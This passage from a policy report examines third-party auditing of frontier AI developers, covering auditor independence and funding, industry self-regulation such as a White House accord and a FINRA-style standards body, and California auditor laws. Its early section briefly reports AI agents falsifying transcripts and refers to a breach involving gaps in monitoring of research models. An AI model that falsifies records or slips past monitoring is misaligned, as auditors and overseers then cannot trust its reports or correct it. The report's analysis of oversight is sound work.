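Another obstacle is that the best proof of a claim may itself be a secret. Several technologies might let an auditor check the claim without learning the secret, but none is ready for use on frontier models:

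- *Proof of training* would show which data and computing power produced a model, so that an auditor could match every large run to a known model.
- *Zero-knowledge proofs* let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. They still need too much computing power for practical use at this scale.
- *Secure enclaves* are sealed areas of a chip where an auditor's secret test can meet a company's secret model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried the method, but only on small models that were not in production.
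- *Data diodes* are one-way connections that could report continuously on a data center without letting anyone send commands back into it.

An auditor may also have to guard against deception by the models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to make very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. The transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified six months later show that an auditor can receive false records even from an honest company. The dates that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look optimistic, because much of the technology is still at the research stage.

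### Independence, payment and the supply of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and audit firms to keep auditing separate from consulting. They say people should normally wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also say auditors should disclose their financial ties and contract terms, and that auditors' pay should not depend on the audit's result. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavorable conclusion.

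They also want firms to avoid depending on any single client. In other fields, concern typically begins when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. At 10%, a firm that charged a developer $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in total fees, and it would be hard to earn the rest from the few other frontier developers. The authors accept that AI may need a higher limit. A large accounting firm would easily stay below the limit but would need specialists to do much of the technical work, which the authors would allow if one lead auditor took responsibility for the whole audit.

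None of these rules changes who pays the assessors. Philanthropists and developers now fund most assessors. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, saw a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate. The month before, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

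Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers, and an industry-wide levy. They do not choose among these because there is little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, however, they require that the money come from someone other than the audited company.

Insurance can give inspectors a reason to be strict. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 businessmen to found an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. An inspector that also insures a boiler loses money if it approves a bad one. This incentive would be weaker for the worst AI risks, because a catastrophe could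 cost far more than any insurer could pay, and some insurers have already begun to exclude harm from AI. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI.

To increase the supply of auditors, they propose an accreditation program with a basic tier and specialties such as biosecurity, and training for academics to work on audits part-time. They also want an independent body, modeled on the American overseer of financial auditors, that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. Good auditors might avoid the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit, so they favor limited legal protection for work done in good faith. They warn that this protection must not leave both the developer and the auditor free of liability for the same harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that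 a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

More auditors would not necessarily mean better audits. The policy researcher Keller Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that in a market of competing auditors, speed and cost will always come before safety. He compares such a market to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency would not give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor.

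"Always" is too strong, since an auditor with a poor reputation may be of little use to a client that wants to impress customers or insurers. But Scholl identifies a real conflict in the plan, because a larger pool of auditors gives the public more expertise but also gives the developer more chances to find a lenient one. Standard contracts and disclosure would help a little, but having someone other than the developer choose the auditor would help more.

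Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside it in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarized AVERI's purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that studies and promotes audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It does plan pilot audits with companies to show that the methods work.

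At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage reports that no donor provides most of the money. The donors include foundations, investors, and several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no current executives. METR refuses gifts from these companies' employees. Five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, offered AVERI free use of their models. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, works on insurance for AI and could gain business if audits became common. These ties matter less for a think tank than for an auditor, but they are relevant when AVERI proposes rules on who may pay auditors.

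AVERI also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessors that published its first standard, AEF-1, in late 2025. AEF-1 covers matters such as how evaluators disclose their financial ties and any limits on their access and right to publish. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold one. For now, auditors have no agreed set of requirements for certifying that a developer has reached AAL-2.

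### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members use outside assessors and identifies three functions they serve.

Confirmation means checking the company's own work. An assessor might rerun a test on which a model scored just below a danger threshold, or ask whether a hacking contest measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. Robustness means testing the model with the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise the company lacks, as when a biologist helps design a test. This may improve the test, but it gives outsiders no independent opinion of the result.

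The Forum's report describes weaknesses in each approach. A reviewer who reads a company's safety argument learns how safeguards are supposed to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. A failed attack on a model proves little if the testers were not very skilled. Brundage and colleagues would agree with much of this, but their auditor is meant to serve everyone who relies on a company's claims, while the assessor in the Forum's report mainly helps the company make decisions.

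That difference affects the scope. The Forum's report covers models and their safeguards and explicitly excludes auditing and compliance with regulations. Developers choose when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. An assessor hired on this basis might find that a safeguard fails, but would have no obvious reason to ask who approved the release or whether the safety team had objected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The Forum also accepts that sufficiently independent employees can do some of the open-ended testing, whereas Brundage and colleagues think a company's internal auditors are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

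The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, while protecting training data and model weights. It suggests that a version of the model with limited safety training may help with some tests. Brundage and colleagues consider such versions necessary to establish how dangerous a model could be if its safeguards failed, and at AAL-3 they want auditors to see the weights and training data too. Sharing only the minimum makes sense when the company has asked a precise question, because each extra document could leak, but it works badly when the auditor is looking for something the company has not noticed or does not want found, because nobody can say in advance which document will matter.

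The Forum says least about publication. It wants assessors to report their methods and results fully and give the developer useful recommendations, but it leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work and gives assessors no right to publish. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and senior executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the auditor would confirm is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic has since gone well beyond the Forum's report by giving up any veto over METR's assessments, but other Forum members are not obliged to do the same.

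## Industry self-regulation: the White House Accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

An industry can agree on common rules for audits, and pay someone to apply them, without a law. In September 2026, six American companies signed a short agreement at the White House on safety controls. The same month, news outlets reported that three of them planned to set up a standards body modeled on the regulator of American stockbrokers.

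### The four layers of the Accord

President Donald Trump and executives from the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the same day.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

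1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
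4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

The Hugging Face breach shows how the layers might help. An internal team could have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring beforehand, an outside auditor could have found it if the team missed it, and the directors could have asked why nobody had closed it.

But an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" is measuring them against the company's own intentions. If a developer never planned to monitor its internal research models, an auditor could truthfully report that its monitoring worked as intended. The Accord shares this weakness with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

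The National Law Review notes that the accord contains no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no test methods and no duty to publish results. It does not specify what a board committee must do about a serious finding, and it names no agency to supervise compliance and no penalty for ignoring it. It also had no deadlines when the companies signed it. A developer could limit its auditor to one product and keep the report private without clearly violating the accord.

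Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Five of the six signatories had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, including outside testing of models before release. The 2026 Accord mainly adds an audit of each company's controls and a role for its board.

### Flexibility and its critics

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards much of the vagueness as flexibility, because developers can change their controls as the technology changes and can hire an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit might find a weak process before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, Cato argues, the public and the courts will be better able to tell recklessness from a genuine accident.

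The companies could also act quickly. In late October, Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If a voluntary agreement starts a year before a law does, it could prevent some harm in that year.

Cato's claim that the audits will assure the public of the "highest standards of care" is less convincing. The public may never see the reports, and the Accord contains no standard of care for an auditor to apply. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and what would happen if a new frontier developer declined to sign.

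Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary that quotes her, argues that the signatories promised less than any of them had publicly demanded. Amodei's September essay had gone further than the Accord, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. AI Central also argues that the companies already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so signing required nothing new of them.

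Desai, the chief executive of the certifier Schellman, welcomed the Accord but said that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on an audit scope that left out its biggest risks. Customers could then mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, clear methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

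Those requirements would probably bring business to firms like hers. They could also exclude evaluators who understand models well but have never done a formal audit. Desai accepts that assurance firms cannot do the job alone, because technical evaluators know more about how models behave. She cites a joint service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company as a promising example. The service combines a conventional audit of security controls with quarterly tests of AI agents.

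### What the signatories have done since

The signatories have now accepted some dates. On December 3, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attending for xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, relayed the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies will form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing their internal controls.
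- By January 31, 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to check. In January, for example, a journalist could ask Meta whether it has an auditor and who the auditor is. The dates also cast some doubt on AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all the layers, although a company might meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team.

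The deadlines are awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards for the controls they will audit. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own. In that case, six auditors could work from six different documents, and nobody could compare their conclusions.

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI may not satisfy the third layer. Apollo's work at OpenAI, for example, may produce valuable research without showing whether the company's controls on biological weapons work.

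### Broken promises as deception

The Accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. Cato notes the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, could punish developers for such deception.

Federal law bans deceptive commercial practices. To win a case, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required them to write.

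This remedy can be slow. In the best-known of these cases, Facebook settled FTC charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, paying no fine but accepting an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main method of recovering customers' money. A developer that misled the public about its audits would therefore probably face an order first, and a large penalty only if it violated that order.

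Specific promises are also easier to enforce than vague ones. A statement such as "We hired an external auditor by December 31" is either true or false, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to keep its controls "robust" or had not "aimed" to hold a meeting. The December commitments reached the public through a White House statement, and the FTC would have a stronger case if the companies repeated them in their own documents, where customers might rely on them.

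Someone also has to discover that the claim is false. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, including in its current investigation of several AI developers, but it needs a reason to do so and people who can understand what it receives. If the Accord's audit reports remain private, the FTC may not know what to ask for.

Enforcing promises in this way also perversely discourages developers from making them. A developer that makes no promises cannot be held to any, and cautious lawyers will advise the others to promise less. Anthropic's softer wording on pausing would help it in a deception case, whatever the reasons for the change.

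Developers also complain about uncertainty. Cato asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether the government might use export controls instead of a lawsuit, as it did against Anthropic in June. It warns that an agreement with no stated sanctions lets the executive branch improvise them. A company might hesitate to let an auditor record a serious fault if it cannot predict how officials would use the report.

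### From a federal watchdog to a private one

In July, before the Accord, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a stronger arrangement: a standards body under federal supervision, with a board of independent technical experts to review AI models. The industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would develop tests for cyber and biological threats with government agencies and national laboratories. Hassabis compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

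Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, explains why developers might have wanted such a regulator. In June, government export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its latest Sol model. Both companies considered these measures excessive and wanted more predictable treatment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to plan an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's version.

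On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP story. By then, the government's part in the public-private partnership was in doubt. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on September 24 that the three companies were going ahead "without government oversight". They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

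Two summaries of that story give different reasons why the federal plan had stalled. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had not won enough support inside the administration. 李 added in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller summary in Chinese, that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed new oversight. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Both explanations may be right. Five days after The Information's story appeared, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord, which created no regulator.

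According to these reports, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release,
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents,
- turn developers' voluntary promises into specific requirements that someone can test, and
- certify outside auditors.

A common rule on incidents could be useful quite soon. A deadline for telling victims, for example, might have given the Australian government earlier notice of the Medicare intrusion. Certifying auditors would address Desai's complaint about the Accord, but the companies under audit would have designed the body that certifies their auditors.

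The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same reporting, says people connected with the plan doubted that CAISI had the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models. Some members of the working group wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

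The working group had also discussed possible candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts at SAFA. The names included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who had directed the White House science office under Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan and Prabhakar about the top job, but had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

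The possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. Both would bring rare expertise but have conflicts of interest to manage. METR could need SAFA's certificate to work as an auditor, and the OpenAI Foundation controls one of the companies that SAFA would assess.

It is equally unsettled which developers SAFA would cover. Its planners did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. SAFA would set the capability threshold that decides which models need assessment, so its rules might apply to these developers later. At the start, half of the Accord's signatories could be outside SAFA, the only body that plans to define what their auditors should be.

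The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but this is unconfirmed. Reuters' summary of the December 3 White House statement does not mention SAFA, even though all three of its planners attended the meeting. It is safest to treat SAFA as a plan until the companies publish a charter or name a chief executive.

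### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but much of its power comes from federal law. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to join, and a firm that FINRA expels has to leave that business. FINRA has a staff of roughly 4,000 and more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees pay most of its costs.

FINRA writes rules for its members, usually with the SEC's approval. Its examiners inspect firms regularly, visiting riskier ones more often, and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Investors can look up a broker's disciplinary history in a public database.

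FINRA also decides whether a member may enter certain new lines of business. The Block's *Alpaca wins FINRA approval to custody and clear tokenized stocks* (2026) reports that a brokerage got permission to hold and settle digital versions of shares. A comparable body for AI could require a developer to get approval before releasing a model with a new dangerous capability.

A recent case shows both the reach and the limits of FINRA's enforcement. On November 5, 2026, FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million. A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026) describes allegations that the firm approved more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for believing it knew who the customers were, and that more than 50 customers had submitted a photograph of a landscape instead of an identity document. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to repair its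 programs and hire an independent consultant.

FINRA's examiners could establish these details because they could see the firm's internal records. But the violations began in January 2020, almost seven years before the fine. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time. The fine was also small. Even if all of it were for the 120,000 accounts, it would come to only about $35 for each. A firm that profits from rapid growth might accept a fine of that size.

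FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), had a worse failure in the 1990s, when it owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined price data and found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between buying and selling prices therefore stayed at 25 cents or more, and investors paid the difference. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not adequately enforced its rules and that dealers had too much influence over how it regulated them. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because share prices were public, but outsiders have no comparable record of what AI agents do inside a developer's systems.

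A self-regulator can also miss wrongdoing just outside its scope. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a FINRA member, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority and missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings. SAFA could have a similar gap if its rules covered only models that a company intended to release, since they would then exclude the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

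After the 1996 case, the SEC made NASD accept substantial public representation in its governance. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that on November 2 FINRA asked the SEC to change this by approving a board on which industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. FINRA argues that it no longer owns Nasdaq, that professional staff control its enforcement decisions, and that more industry expertise would help the board. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

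FINRA may be right that the old conflict has gone, but brokerages still have an interest in how strictly it regulates them. FINRA also has to persuade the SEC, which can refuse, whereas SAFA's founders might not need anyone's permission to remove independent members from its board.

### What SAFA would have in common with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, according to the September reports |
|---|---|---|
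| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Money | Mostly fees from more than 3,000 firms | Not reported; Hassabis's July proposal relied on industry funding |
| Rules | Written by FINRA, usually with SEC approval | Written by SAFA |
| Access to records | Can demand documents and testimony | Not reported |
| Examinations | Regular inspections of members | Support for tests before release; SAFA's own testing undecided |
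| Control over new products | Approves some new lines of business | No reported power to stop a release |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Public supervision | SEC | None planned |

Like FINRA, SAFA would write rules for an industry, but it has no confirmed equivalent of the powers that make brokerages comply. A developer could leave SAFA and still release the same model, whereas a brokerage that leaves FINRA can no longer deal with the public.

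Contracts could fill part of this gap. Members could agree to inspections, publication of serious findings and fixed payments for violations, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Large customers and insurers could refuse to deal with developers outside the scheme. Private standards can become hard to avoid when enough buyers insist on them, although FINRA's members have less choice about joining.

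SAFA would also have an advantage over an auditor whom a developer hires directly. If every member paid a levy into a common fund and SAFA assigned the auditor, the auditor would not lose a client by reporting a fault. But SAFA may have very few members. If three companies shared the cost equally, each would provide a third of its budget, far more than the share of fees that raises concern about an audit firm's independence in other fields. SAFA might struggle to survive if Google left, whereas FINRA can anger almost any of its members without that risk.

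If Congress later made SAFA membership compulsory and gave SAFA the legal power to force a developer out of business, it would probably also have to place SAFA under an agency's supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use government power without supervision.

### Entry and antitrust

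A standards body for AI could protect the companies that create it from competition. AI Central makes this charge against the Accord, whose text says it may "over time" make sense to turn the four layers into law. The signatories would then have written the rules and shown that they complied before the rules applied to anyone else, while smaller companies would have to build the necessary teams and committees from scratch. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also called the developers' safety campaign a "moat" against competitors.

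Some in the industry have the same worry about SAFA. 李 reports fears that it could become a new barrier to entry and leave developers of open models with little say over standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organization would solve the underlying problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution.

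A standard's design determines how much it hurts newcomers. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing but could be a tenth of a small developer's budget. A high capability threshold would spare most small developers the expense. Open models are a harder case, because a developer cannot monitor a model that other people run on their own computers. A rule that required continuous monitoring after release would effectively ban open models.

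The companies can partly answer this criticism, because SAFA's planned threshold would depend on what a model can do, so a newcomer with a weaker model would not need an assessment. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted federal oversight first, which is some evidence that they were not simply trying to avoid outside control. AI Central responds that binding rules can suit large companies very well because they can afford to comply. The two sides could test their claims by looking at who votes on the threshold, since the critics' concern would be justified if the three founders could set it just below the level of a rival's next model.

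Cooperation between rivals also carries legal risk, because American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. It also reported that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development.

A shared test for biological weapons knowledge would be fairly easy to defend under antitrust law, since each company could still decide what to build and what to charge. An agreement to delay the next generation of models by six months would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Good motives might not be an adequate defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

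In 1988 the Court let stand a verdict against a steel company for its part in capturing a standards body. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic pipes. Open membership, published reasons and a fair chance for rivals to object would therefore give SAFA's founders some legal protection and make its standards more credible.

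Federal supervision would also have helped SAFA with antitrust law. Courts have exempted some joint conduct in the securities markets from antitrust law because the SEC oversees it. SAFA could not use that argument without a federal agency overseeing it. Unless Congress grants an exemption, SAFA's founders may be able to agree on how to test their models but not on how fast to build them, which Amodei had asked the industry to discuss in September.

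## Private verifiers under state law: California and Illinois

The companies planning SAFA wanted to decide who was fit to audit them. In California, a state agency will instead decide which auditors to officially recognize. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. In July, Illinois had passed SB 315, which requires large developers to undergo an audit every year but lets them choose the auditor.

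### How an auditor becomes an IVO

SB 813 creates an official title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who have shown they can assess AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the title is awarded by the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's Department of Technology. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. Companies, nonprofits, universities and individuals can all apply, and will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use.

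When the agency writes the criteria, it must consider at least whether an applicant can assess risks and explain how it does so, whether it has enough technical staff, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may take money from those companies at "reasonable market rates", but its pay must not depend on the result, and the IVO must not depend on the companies for its operations or management.

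The rule on operational dependence could cause problems for evaluators such as METR, which refuses fees but accepts free credits from developers. The agency will have to decide whether such gifts make an evaluator dependent. The law is clearer on ordinary fees, but not very strict. A developer can still choose its IVO and stop using one it dislikes, and the law does not limit the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client.

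The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider grounds including conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and material misrepresentations in audit reports. But the agency may struggle to discover misrepresentations, such as reports of tests that were never run, because nobody has to send it the audit reports. Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature once a year, but only on its methods and on changes to its governance, funding and application details. If the agency uses all the time it has, the first annual reports will not be due until 2029.

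To identify suitable standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will bring knowledge that a state agency probably lacks, but their employers will gain some influence over the standards for their own auditors.

### Controls or models?

Both California laws use the term "covered AI audit" for an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. For the leading developers, the most important such law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could therefore check whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed a model when the company's framework required a review.

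An earlier, more ambitious draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had a covered audit assess whether an AI system itself met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final definition focuses on the company's procedures rather than the model, so a covered audit has much the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The definition also leaves the position of technical evaluators unclear. Under SB 813, an IVO is a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor is someone who conducts covered audits, but an IVO need not audit legal compliance to register. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, for instance, examined what OpenAI's agents had done, not whether OpenAI had broken California law. The agency will have to decide whether an organization that does only this kind of work can become an IVO.

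### The abandoned liability protection

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep their records. Legislators turned it into a bill on AI in 2025 and then weakened it in stages.

| Version | Supervisor | Task of the private body | Help for a developer in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney general | Certify models and applications | Certification is a defense to liability |
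| Revised version, 2025 | Attorney general | Certify models and applications | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New standards commission | Assess risks and mitigation as an IVO | No defense or presumption |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks as an IVO | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

Under the first version, a developer whose certified model had injured someone or damaged their property could have used the certificate to defeat the claim, even if the victim could show that the developer had been careless. Under the revised version, the victim could still have won, but only by overcoming a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Now a judge or jury may consider an audit and decide how much weight to give it.

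This changes the incentive to be audited. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has a 4% chance each year of facing a $500 million lawsuit, and that the victim would win half of such cases. The expected cost is $10 million a year. A certificate that defeated every claim would save the developer all of it. A presumption that cut the victim's chance of winning to 30% would save $4 million. An audit that was only one piece of evidence and cut the chance to 45% would save $1 million, about the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit.

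An audit can also hurt the developer that buys it. If the developer ignores an auditor's warning of a fault and the victim's lawyers obtain the report, the victim's chance of winning might rise to 70%, which would add $4 million to the developer's expected cost. SB 813 therefore gives developers a modest reason to buy an audit if they expect a good result, and a reason to avoid one if they suspect a problem. This could change if enough customers insisted on an IVO's report, because they would then take its absence as a bad sign.

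The original bill would have increased demand for audits, but probably for lenient ones. A certificate that protects a developer in lawsuits has the same legal value however easily the developer obtained it, so developers would have looked for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses. The attorney general would have had to prevent this by supervising certifiers closely. Dropping the protection was therefore defensible, but legislators gave developers no other strong reason to volunteer for audits in its place.

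### The missing commission

The January 2026 draft of SB 813 included a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated IVOs. In a later draft, the commission would also have developed standards for their audits, including an "advanced safety standard" that went beyond compliance with the law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the January draft, names Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification of AI, as the bill's source.

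Legislators removed the commission and the state-written standards on August 24. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the change but still called a single-state system of IVOs "premature". Six days later the Senate approved the amended bill by 37 votes to 0.

Without the commission, no public body in California is responsible for writing a test that a safe developer should pass. The agency will instead look for existing standards, and few good ones exist for frontier models. In June, when SB 813 still included the commission, the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network (2026) praised SB 813 and AB 1405 as a "thoughtful and durable framework".

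### The register of auditors

AB 1405 applies to a much wider group than SB 813. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. To register, an auditor must list its certifications, the state laws it audits against and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency publishes this information without testing the auditor's quality, and includes a notice that it does not endorse the auditor.

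Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
- They may not audit a system or control that they helped to design or operate.
- They may not assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months.
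- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier draft of the last rule also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets an auditor sign a favorable report and immediately apply for a job there. Because developers and assessors recruit the same experts, this is a real temptation.

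The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The report must set out the audit's scope, its results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must suggest a remedy for each fault where appropriate. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including any important gaps in access, so a company that withheld its training records, for example, could not show customers the complete report without revealing that it had done so. But AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report, send it to the state or show it to anyone else.

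Legislators also dropped a rule in earlier drafts that prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The contract between the company and its auditor will therefore usually determine what the auditor may reveal. Dropping the rule could help the public if an auditor negotiated terms like METR's with Anthropic, but most auditors have less bargaining power than METR, and a developer is likely to insist on secrecy.

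AB 1405 contains no explicit ban on misrepresentation either. An auditor must sign a statement that it followed the law's requirements, and ordinary fraud law still applies. Only SB 813 mentions misrepresentation, as a ground for suspending an IVO. A registered auditor that is not an IVO could still face consequences for a false report, because it would probably have breached its duty to exercise impartial professional judgment.

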